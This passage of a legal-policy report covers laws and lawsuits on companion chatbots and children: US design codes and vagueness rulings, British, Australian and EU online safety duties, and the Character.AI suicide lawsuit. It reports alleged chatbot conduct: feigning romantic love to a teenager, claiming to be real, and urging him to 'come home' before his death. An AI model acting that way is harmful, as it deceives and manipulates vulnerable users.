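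3. In March 2025 the district court blocked the whole act again. It reasoned that a company can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without examining the service's content, so the act regulated speech by its content and probably failed the strictest constitutional test, as Inside Privacy's *District Court Enjoins Enforcement of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* explains. In case that was wrong, it also blocked seven provisions individually.
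4. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed about the act as a whole. A taxi app can count its child users without judging any content, and NetChoice had not examined such cases. But the court kept the block on five provisions because they were too vague.

| Provision | Position after March 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks to children | Blocked | Free speech |
| 90 days to correct a violation after notice | Blocked | Tied to the risk assessment |
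| Four limits on the use of children's data | Blocked | Vagueness |
| Ban on certain manipulative designs | Blocked | Vagueness |
| Estimate users' ages, or give everyone a child's protections | No longer blocked; back before the district court | Free-speech challenge unresolved |
| Most other duties, such as high-privacy defaults | No longer blocked | Court must still decide whether they can stand without the 90-day period |

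Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice stressed that five of the six provisions it had challenged were still blocked, while EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) welcomed the revival of much of the rest of the act. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief in the case. NetChoice won more of what matters for chatbots, because the blocked provisions include the act's most direct rules on using what a child confides and on manipulating a child into harmful choices.

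The surviving duties may not take effect soon either. California agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice renewed its challenge in 2024, and Holland & Knight (2026) expected that the act might remain unenforceable for some time. As of July 2026, NetChoice's timeline of the case listed nothing after the March ruling.

### The phrases the court found too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws that affect speech. In the March 2026 opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) objected to two phrases.

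The act forbade companies to use a child's information in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child". California gave sexual exploitation and the promotion of tobacco as clear examples, but Smith thought the harder questions concerned sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the act gave no guidance. The words "a child" added to the vagueness, because a product with millions of young users might break the law if one of them reacted badly. The act also banned manipulative designs, which it called "dark patterns". That ban failed for the same reason, because the act defined the designs but did not define the harm.

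The other phrase was "the best interests of children". Some data practices were lawful only if the company could show a compelling reason that they served those interests. California argued that its family courts apply a best-interests standard every day. Smith replied that a family judge considers one child, with evidence about that child's life, whereas a company must decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its product.

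California also relied on the words "reason to know", which limited liability to companies that had some warning of the harm. This did not help, because a company can't know that something is materially detrimental until it knows what "materially detrimental" means.

The British code uses almost the same language without this difficulty. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, and the code comes with detailed guidance from a regulator that will answer questions. The Ninth Circuit complained that California had provided no statutory guidance, which suggests that a revised act might survive the challenge if it defined its terms. EPIC likewise argues that California could amend the act.

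### Codes that name the harm or the feature

Vermont and Nebraska passed their own codes in 2025. EPIC finds that both avoid the terms the Ninth Circuit rejected. Vermont imposes a minimum duty of care against reasonably foreseeable emotional distress and compulsive use, among other harms. This keeps the duty open-ended but narrows what companies must prevent. Nebraska relies more on tools that let children and parents turn off features that prolong use.

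South Carolina's code, which took effect when the governor signed it on 5 February 2026, combines these approaches. DLA Piper (2026) contrasts it with earlier codes because it imposes a duty of reasonable care and also lists specific design features and requires default safeguards. The code applies to almost any public online service that minors are known to use, if the service's owner is large enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age Appropriate Code Design Act* gives annual revenue above $25 million as one of three tests of size, so the code covers ChatGPT.

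Companies must take reasonable care in how they use minors' data and design their products to prevent harms such as severe emotional distress and "compulsive usage". The statute defines compulsive usage as persistent, repetitive use that "substantially limits one or more of a user's major life activities", such as sleeping, eating, learning or communicating. A boy who talks to a chatbot until four every morning fits this definition. It is less clear whether it covers a girl who sleeps and studies normally but has stopped seeing her friends, because she still communicates all evening with a chatbot.

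The code's list of design features suits chatbots better. It covers features that "encourage or increase" the time a minor spends on a service, and gives seven examples, including gamification and notifications. Daily streaks clearly qualify, though the Californian and New York lists of prohibited harms do not name them. A farewell designed to keep a child talking probably qualifies too, because the test is whether the feature prolongs use. The company must let minors turn such features off unless the service cannot function without them, and must apply the protective settings by default to accounts it knows belong to minors.

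NetChoice sued four days after the signing. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the harms vaguely defined. In a later motion, NetChoice asked how much use counts as persistent and whether a child's discomfort at reading Anne Frank's diary could be severe emotional distress. South Carolina's governor and attorney general answered in *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (McMaster and Wilson, 2026) that every law has difficult cases at its edges, and that a challenger must show more than this to defeat a whole statute. The motion was still pending in July 2026.

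McMaster and Wilson also addressed whether their code covers harm to a single unusually sensitive child. The code refers to harm to "minors" in the plural, so they read it as covering conduct that would harm minors as a group, including older teenagers, but not unusual reactions. This reading gives companies a clearer standard, but it weakens the code for companion chatbots, because the worst harm may fall on a few isolated or ill children while most users are unharmed.

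Legislators can also avoid the problem by regulating a feature without mentioning harm. California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, which it defines by whether the feed selects content using information about the user. A company can therefore check its own code without studying addiction, even though "addictive" sounds at least as vague as "well-being". The Ninth Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge to the term "addictive feeds" in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a separate case with the same name. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a district judge again refused to block the law in August 2026. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) reads the Ninth Circuit's decisions on SB 976 and the design code as a guide to drafting. For chatbots, those decisions favour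 limits on memory, notifications and session length over a ban on anything that makes a child dependent.

### Why duties are more exposed than lists

Open-ended duties invite vagueness challenges because the Constitution requires fair notice of what the law demands, and courts and regulators decide much of what these duties require only after companies have acted. A specific rule, such as a one-hour limit on a conversation, gives companies that notice in advance.

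Lists of prohibited harms can also be vague, as New York's bans on flattery and "personal opinions" show, but a court can strike out one item and leave the rest. If a law consists mainly of a single duty and a court finds that duty vague, little of the law remains. South Carolina's law combines a duty of care with default settings and user controls, which could survive even if the duty did not.

Supporters of general duties reply that negligence law has used an equally general standard, reasonable care, for generations. McMaster and Wilson add that "emotional distress" is a familiar term in tort law, and that psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual uses the word "severe" more than 1,000 times. They also note that courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

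They are right about the amount of care required, but the Ninth Circuit objected to the vague description of the harm. A company can't work out how hard it must try to prevent a harm unless it knows what the harm is. Most negligence cases don't raise this problem, because everyone agrees that a broken leg is an injury. A law that required reasonable care to prevent "material detriment to well-being" would be nearly as vague as the one the court blocked.

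Negligence claims also begin with a person who has already been hurt. The jury hears about that person's life, much as a family judge hears about one child's, and decides whether the company's carelessness contributed to the harm. Under a design code, a company must predict the effects on all its young users, and the state may seek penalties without proving that any particular child was injured. If a negligent violation of California's act affected a million children, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. Companies have a stronger claim to advance notice of what the law requires when penalties this large depend on a prediction.

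A duty of care is therefore fairly safe from a vagueness challenge if the statute uses tort law's thresholds for harm as well as its standard of care. "Severe emotional distress" and self-harm have reasonably settled meanings, but dependence and loneliness do not. To cover these milder relational harms, legislators will have to either define them by their effects on daily life, as South Carolina does with compulsive usage, or regulate the features that cause them.

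North Carolina's May bill on loyalty is at particular risk of a vagueness challenge, because it applies a best-interests test to a whole class of users, including adults. California's SB 1119 looks safer on this point because its risk assessment concerns severe harm "to a reasonable child", so a company need not anticipate the most sensitive child. But the assessment might face the free-speech problem that defeated the one in the 2022 act, because most of a chatbot's risks come from the content of its messages to children. California could argue that a company's assessment of its own product's behavior differs from an opinion about other people's speech.

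### Adults outside the codes

These codes generally stop protecting users at 18. Once a user in Britain turns 18, a companion app may treat her as an adult and turn profiling on by default, even if she has confided in it every night since she was 15. Ordinary data protection law still requires the company to assess high-risk uses of anyone's data and places extra restrictions on its use of health information. But no British standard makes an adult's best interests a primary consideration in design.

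Some adults benefit indirectly. Both the British code and the Californian act let a company avoid establishing its users' ages if it gives everyone the protections designed for children. This helps a lonely forty-year-old without anyone having to identify him as vulnerable. He loses the benefit if the company checks ages instead, which it has a reason to do if it earns more from adults when their use is less restricted.

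Extending a code to vulnerable adults would be harder than raising the age limit. Age is a crude but usable test of vulnerability, whereas bereavement, mental illness and isolation come and go, and many people would rather not declare them. A company could look for signs of them in conversations, but it would then be profiling people on the sensitive information that a privacy code is meant to protect. It would be less intrusive to give every adult the protective settings by default and let them opt out. US courts might resist this more than they resist codes for children, because states have less power to restrict what adults may see and hear.

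## Online safety duties in Britain, Australia and the European Union

Britain, Australia and the European Union all have general online safety laws, which protect adults as well as children, though they do more for children. These laws require companies to look for dangers in their own services and reduce them, and a regulator can check that they have done so before anyone has proved an injury. The drafters were mainly thinking of social media, where one user's post harms another, so the laws fit awkwardly with companion chatbots, which write the messages themselves.

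### How Britain's single duty became several

The British idea that online platforms should owe their users a single duty of care came largely from Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, who developed it for the Carnegie UK Trust in 2018 and 2019. They borrowed it from workplace safety law. Since 1974 British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and each employer has to work out what that means in its own workplace. In April 2019 the government's Online Harms White Paper proposed a single statutory duty of care, with a regulator to enforce it.

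Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes several "duties of care" on companies. A company must assess in writing the risk that people will encounter illegal content on its service. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks from content that is legal but harmful to them, such as posts that promote suicide or eating disorders. It must then take proportionate measures against those risks. What counts as proportionate depends on the findings of the assessments and on the company's size and capacity.

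Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, lists suitable measures in codes of practice. A company that takes the measures in a code counts as complying with the corresponding safety duty. It may choose other measures, but must record them and how they meet the duty. A company that follows a code must still assess its risks properly.

Victoria Nash and Lisa Felton criticised this approach in *Treating the symptoms or the disease?* (2024). Fraser and colleagues, who rely on their analysis, call the result "risk regulation by another name". The difference between this approach and the duty that Woods and Perrin proposed matters most for a risk that no code mentions. Suppose a company discovers that its youngest users spend four hours a night with one affectionate persona. If no code contains a measure against this, the company can take all the listed measures, leave the persona unchanged and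 still meet its safety duties. Under Woods and Perrin's duty, Ofcom could have asked what a careful company would have done about this use.

The Act requires a children's risk assessment to consider features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay. But the Act is mainly concerned with harm from content, and heavy use matters chiefly because it exposes children to more harmful content.

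There is still a good case for the specific duties. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 services, many of them small. In Kaplow's terms *n* is large, and a forum run by two volunteers can follow a list much more easily than it can work out what reasonable care involves. A vague duty backed by heavy fines would also encourage platforms to delete any doubtful speech. In 2022 the government dropped its planned duties on legal content harmful to adults after similar objections. Codes are also easier to change than statutes, and Ofcom has already added to them, as its *Online Safety* (2025) describes.

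These arguments are strong for illegal posts but weaker for dependence on chatbots. Ofcom needs some evidence that a measure works and is worth its cost before recommending it to thousands of companies. Little such evidence exists for measures against dependence, so the codes will probably not cover it for some time. A company that follows the codes therefore has little legal reason to experiment.

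### The chatbots that Britain's Act missed

The Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained how this applies to generative AI in an open letter in November 2024. If users can create a chatbot and make it available to others, as on Character.AI, the chatbot's output counts as user-generated content. A chatbot that searches several websites is a search service.

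Many companion chatbots don't search the live internet or let users share what they produce, which can leave them outside Britain's online safety duties. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a standalone chatbot that generates its own replies and has neither feature. A dedicated companion with one private persona could easily fit that description. The distinction has little to do with danger, since a chatbot that can look up a local crisis service online may be regulated while one that can't is not. The pornography rules don't fill the gap because they exclude text-only material, including written erotic role-play.

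The gap affects many people. In Britain, eight in 10 children and about two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

The case of Grok, a chatbot offered both within the social network X and as a separate product, showed how arbitrary the boundary was. Early in 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026).

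Parliament responded in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 by giving ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots. On 8 December the government began a consultation on how to use that power, which runs until 26 January 2027. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The companies concerned would have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine those that don't up to £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

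The plan covers only illegal content. It would apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not to one that gradually replaces a teenager's friends, because making somebody dependent is not a crime. However, whether encouraging suicide is an offence depends partly on intention, and a chatbot has no intention that a criminal court would recognise. For automated content, the relevant state of mind under the Act is instead that of whoever controls the tool. Unless the new regulations address this, a company that never wanted its chatbot to encourage suicide could argue that the message was not illegal.

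### Australia's code for chatbots

Australia regulated standalone chatbots earlier, but it also did so by regulating their content. Its Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code has applied since March 2026 to services as varied as generative AI, pornography sites and file storage such as Dropbox. Industry bodies drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approved it and enforces it.

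The code treats a chatbot the same way whether or not it offers friendship. Fraser and colleagues explain that a company must assess the risk that its system will generate restricted material, which includes sexually explicit content, self-harm material and instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work. If the risk is medium, it must either keep children out or reduce the risk of harmful output. A company that relies on safeguards against such output must regularly test and update them.

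This gives companies a useful incentive to build better filters, which can spare them from checking ages. But the tiers are a poor guide to relational harm. A companion that writes pornography on request is high-risk under the code, even if it remembers nothing from one day to the next. Another that remembers birthdays and tells a thirteen-year-old every evening how much it has missed her may have few obligations because it never uses crude language.

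Suitably qualified people must carry out the written assessment, and the company must be able to show that its method was reasonable. The assessment must consider design features and how many users are children. The code also refers to future guidance from the regulator, and Fraser and colleagues suggest that eSafety could use it to bring in relational risks.

The code also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the marketplace on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If a developer downloads an open model from one of them, removes its safeguards and sells it as a virtual girlfriend, eSafety may struggle to find the developer but can still find the platform. The platform must require its customers to comply with Australian law and the code, enforce those terms, give users a way to complain, and report to eSafety. Fraser and colleagues read "customers" as including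 both those who supply models and those who build on them. The platform can close an account or remove a model, but copies already downloaded will still work.

Fraser and colleagues consider the code the most balanced of the approaches they compare and a promising template for other countries. They disclose that one of them holds an honorary advisory position with eSafety. Their praise is fair on oversight, but the code does little about relationships, as they acknowledge.

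They put the maximum penalty at A$49.9 million, slightly too high for when they were writing. The maximum is 30,000 penalty units, which Australian law uses to keep fines in line with inflation, and a company can face five times the basic amount. At the 2025 value of A$330 a unit, this comes to A$49.5 million. The government has since valued 60,000 units at A$109 million for companies, so the maximum is now probably about A$54.5 million. A company incurs the penalty only if it breaches the code, eSafety directs it to comply, and it then fails to do so.

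eSafety had already begun to look at companion apps before the code applied to them. In October 2025 it used separate reporting powers to make Character.AI and the companies behind Nomi, Chai and Chub AI explain how they protected children. The code gave it specific obligations to enforce, but not for long, because Parliament has now voted to replace it.

### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The new duty takes effect in about a year and replaces the industry codes (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The reasons for the change go back to an independent review of the existing law, which found that some harms were "not properly captured by a focus on content" (quoted in Parliament of Australia, *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*).

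Under the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a company's central obligation is to "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment", which is close to what Woods and Perrin had proposed for Britain. What is reasonably practicable depends first on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the company knew or ought to have known, and which precautions were available and suitable. Cost and the effect on privacy are considered only after these factors, including whether either is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

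*Digital Duty of Care*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, describes the Australian duty as one to take reasonable steps, but the duty is probably stricter. Under the Hand formula, the hypothetical startup discussed earlier could leave out a crisis safeguard that cost $130 per conversation and prevented $100 of expected harm. In Australia it would probably have to install the safeguard, because $130 is not out of all proportion to $100.

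In the September draft, the meaning of a "safe online environment" depends on the user's age. The draft protects everyone from a list of seriously harmful material and conduct, including encouraging suicide or self-harm. It also protects children from a second list, which includes pornography and bullying, and from harms caused by design features. In May, the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) had named AI systems and bot accounts among the features that companies would have to make safe, but the five design features named in the September draft all come from social media, such as endless feeds and view counts.

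Chatbots returned to the bill in October, when the government accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes its wording from the Guardian. The amendment covers chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy" and makes a child more dependent on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said the day before that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a wake-up call.

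The amendment expands the definition of harm to include chatbots building emotional intimacy with children, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains, but doesn't forbid children to use chatbots. The company must still do only what is reasonably practicable, so the law is less absolute than Stan makes it sound by writing that it will bar this behaviour. One sentimental reply that slips past a well-tested system shouldn't put the company in breach, though it might under New York's list.

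Another provision in the draft states that harm can come from "any combination of material and conduct". This suits relational harm unusually well, because a regulator could find that a year of messages together caused harm even if no single message did.

The words "in place of human relationships" will be harder to apply. A boy who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day but still plays football with his friends may be dependent on it without having replaced anybody. If a girl had no friends to begin with, the chatbot may be keeping her from making some, but nobody can point to a friendship it displaced. Adults get no protection from dependence, because for them the duty concerns dangerous material, much as the older laws do.

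Australia also differs from Britain in what a company gains by following official guidance. eSafety may publish guidelines to help companies meet the duty, but the draft's provisions on the duty do not treat a company that follows the guidelines as having complied. A company that has followed every one may still have to explain why it ignored a risk it knew about. Nash and Felton found this feature missing in Britain, and it also makes companies nervous. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, separately discusses the clarity of the standard, the definitions of harm and the burden of risk assessments.

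The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and agreed to a private right of action to get them. Individuals and groups will be able to sue companies that breach the duty, and Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that they can claim damages. An external complaints body will offer a faster route than the courts. The Greens also secured higher fines, of A$109 million or up to 5 per cent of global revenue.

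The opposition attacked the law's "undefined concepts of harm", and the US ambassador warned that vague definitions and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both complaints resemble those NetChoice made in California, but Australian courts don't strike down statutes for vagueness as American courts do. Repeal is a more serious threat to the law than a court challenge. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. By then the duty may have been in force for only a few months.

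### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 reserves its most demanding duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital Duty of Care*, these companies must identify, analyse and assess the "systemic risks" linked to their services. They must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the design of their services. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

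The Act's systemic risks include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights and elections, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. The preamble also mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Dependence on a chatbot would fit here, for adults as well as children. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) points out that Australia's duty is much narrower, since in practice it is unlikely to cover risks to democracy or freedom of expression. If a popular AI companion slowly shifted its users' political opinions, that would be a systemic risk in Europe but probably not a breach in Australia.

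Few AI companions are subject to these duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do. ChatGPT might be covered as a search engine, because OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search feature in 2025. At the start of 2026, the European Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot and was still examining ChatGPT. Even if the Commission designates the search feature, OpenAI could argue that conversations about loneliness are not searches.

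The EU law, like the British one, covers a chatbot built into a social network more readily than the same chatbot on its own. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X, a large platform, had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service.

The size threshold of 45 million users makes sense for risks to elections, which depend on how many people a service reaches, but it is also a problem because relational harm depends more on how intensely each person uses the product. An app with 200,000 isolated users who talk to it every night could do a great deal of damage without approaching that size.

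The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission has been preparing since it reviewed EU consumer law in 2024, could avoid both limits because consumer law applies to businesses of any size, whether or not they host other people's content. The Commission's 2025 consultation covered addictive design, manipulative interfaces, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for action against addictive features and for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions.

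EU consumer law forbids unfair practices that lead an average consumer to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission interprets this to include a decision to continue using a service. A farewell that keeps people talking might therefore already be unlawful, but a regulator would have to show that it was likely to change what an average consumer did. An explicit rule on addictive design could regulate the feature directly, much as South Carolina's code does, and could protect adults too. Whether it helped with AI companions would depend on whether it covered more than autoplay and streaks. Flattery and feigned affection can prolong a conversation just as effectively, and they are harder to define.

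The Commission's KIDS Act proposal addresses emotional dependence more directly but is aimed at minors. The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers adults, though violations are difficult to prove, as described earlier.

### What companies must write down

These laws all rely on companies to describe their own risks, but they differ in what the description must contain and who can read it.

| Law | What the company writes | Who reads it | Is emotional reliance a named risk? |
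|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Assessments of illegal content and, where children are likely users, of content harmful to them | Ofcom; the largest services must also publish summaries | No |
| Australia's code | An assessment of the risk of restricted material, and yearly compliance reports | eSafety | No |
| Australia's digital duty (September draft, with the October amendment) | A yearly assessment of all reasonably foreseeable risks, and of the measures against them | eSafety, within 30 days of asking | Yes, for children |
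| Digital Services Act | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, and of the measures against them | The Commission, independent auditors and, with some redactions, the public | No, but risks to mental well-being are |

Naming dependence as a risk matters because companies are unlikely to raise it themselves. If a form has a box for self-harm but none for dependence, the person filling it in will write about self-harm. An open phrase such as "all reasonably foreseeable risks" should in principle cover both, but it gives the company more room to decide that dependence is too uncertain to include. The Australian amendment removes that discretion where children are concerned.

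The Australian draft also requires the most detail. A company must record how effective it expects each measure to be, on what basis, and for how long. If it predicts that a reminder will cut conversations after midnight by a fifth, someone can check that prediction the following year. The company must keep each assessment for at least six years, which is long enough to compare what it knew with what it changed. It must also make a new assessment before any change that could introduce new risks, which would surely include giving a chatbot a better memory or a more affectionate voice.

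A candid assessment that satisfies a regulator could later help a claimant in court, particularly in Australia, where users will be able to sue. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to write as little as the law allows. eSafety can set requirements for the form and detail of assessments, which should make evasive ones easier to spot.

A regulator that reads only the assessments it requests will also miss problems. Ofcom and eSafety can't study thousands of assessments a year, so many will go unread until something goes wrong. The EU partly solves this by involving auditors and the public, but only for services that are already well known. Australia's bill would let researchers obtain data from companies and allow the use of "sock puppet" identities, so a tester could presumably pose as a lonely fourteen-year-old and compare the chatbot's behaviour with the company's account of it. The September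 draft would still give parents no right to see the assessment itself.

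## Lawsuits by users and families against chatbot companies

American parents can sue a chatbot company to find out what it knew about its product's risks. If the judge doesn't dismiss the case early, they can usually demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Families began suing chatbot makers in October 2024, a year before the first state law on companion chatbots took effect. The families rely mainly on negligence and product liability, so their cases test how an open-ended duty applies to real conversations.

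### The death of Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her allegations, which no jury heard.

According to Garcia, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. He and one of these characters said they loved each other, and it asked him not to entertain the romantic or sexual interest of other women. Another took part in a passionate kissing scene with him. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room, and he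 gave up basketball. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he had fallen in love with. A therapist who didn't know about the app thought social media was to blame. His parents took his phone away, but he found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her right now. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

The harm lists that New York and California passed in 2025 would not have covered much of this. Neither forbids a chatbot from expressing love to a child, and SB 243's rules on sexual content seem to leave out written role-play. The last messages don't mention death, so a filter for suicidal language could easily have missed them. A suicide protocol might have helped earlier, because Garcia also complained of remarks characters had made about suicide. California's SB 1119 would have covered far more, through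 its provisions on romantic interest, daily use and memory. But California wrote that list after Garcia's allegations had become widely known, so its good fit with this case is little evidence of how well it will cover the next one.

### The ruling of May 2025

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what the app had done to Sewell.

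| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Continues | The app is a product as far as the claim concerns defects in the app itself |
| Negligence | Continues | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence per se (breaking a safety law) | Continues | Neither side had properly argued whether the role-play was simulated sexual activity under a Florida law protecting under-16s |
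| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Continues | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | Access to the app might not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough |

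The claim of intentionally inflicted distress was the only one to fail, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The negligence ruling is the one that matters most for other families. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son, which is the usual ground for a duty of care in such cases. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule, under which anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. If other courts follow her, a chatbot maker can't escape a lawsuit just by showing that it never had custody of the user.

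The unjust enrichment claim comes closest to a duty of loyalty, because it concerns what the company gained rather than what Sewell lost. Garcia alleged that the company used his data to hold his attention and collect more. Eric Goldman, a law professor and prominent critic of the ruling, objects that almost every business keeps customers' data and uses it to win repeat business. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he predicts that this claim would not have lasted. He is probably right, since a theory that also covers ordinary loyalty cards is too broad to identify what is wrong with a manipulative companion.

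Conway also kept Google in the case. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot model at Google, which declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Google later contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI, knowing the dangers. Conway held that this could make Google liable both as the maker of a defective component and for aiding the company's wrongdoing. Goldman warns that the component theory could make any developer liable for whatever others build with its model, which would discourage developers from sharing models. The founders argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Conway let them raise the argument again after Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence.

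### Defects in the app and ideas within it

Conway drew her distinction between defects in the app and ideas expressed within it from older cases. A Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, who alleged that the app had distracted the driver. A federal court in Connecticut refused to treat a video game as a product when a mother alleged that it had inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from the game's ideas.

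Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. The lack of age checks, reporting tools and any way to exclude indecent content resembles the fault alleged in the Lyft app. The human mannerisms of Character.AI's characters are harder to classify. The characters typed "uhm" and stammered to seem nervous. These mannerisms were a design decision, but Sewell encountered them only as words. Conway counted them among the design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning could cover almost anything, since a chatbot's design makes possible everything it says.

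Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is expression, and that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing its messages to users. He also thought that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment barred governments from requiring them. A month later, the Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, though it did not approve them for every kind of service.

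His criticism is strongest for affection and flattery, where the alleged defect is the words themselves, and much weaker for a missing session limit or crisis alert. A jury would not need to judge any opinion the chatbot expressed to decide whether a careful company would have stopped a child's session after three hours.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert this right for its users, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected, but in her view it had not explained why words strung together by a language model communicate ideas in the same way. She drew on an opinion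 in *Moody v. NetChoice* in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes any expressive choice when an AI system decides what to remove from a platform.

Garcia's lawyers overstated the result. Tech Justice Law wrote in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway had left the question open, and the company could have raised it again after both sides had gathered evidence.

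Goldman thinks she should have recognised the output as speech straight away, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the real uncertainty is who the speaker is. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, finds "a mountain of case-law precedent" for the company's claim that courts dismiss such lawsuits against media companies, even after a child's suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents who blamed their son's suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's songs.

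Private messages may be a closer comparison than songs, which are the same for every listener, because a chatbot writes each reply for one person and may draw on months of what that person has confided. In 2019, Massachusetts' highest court upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, largely by phone and text, and rejected her free-speech defence. Minnesota's highest court gave speech more protection in 2014, when it struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. Both courts treated the words as speech and still allowed some liability, and a court could do the same with a chatbot's replies.

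FIRE, a free-speech group, urged prompt review by a higher court in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Companies have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this case settled before an appeals court had decided the question.

### Section 230 and text that a company's own model writes

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but generally not Facebook. The immunity applies only if the claim treats the service as a publisher and the harmful information came entirely from others. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider.

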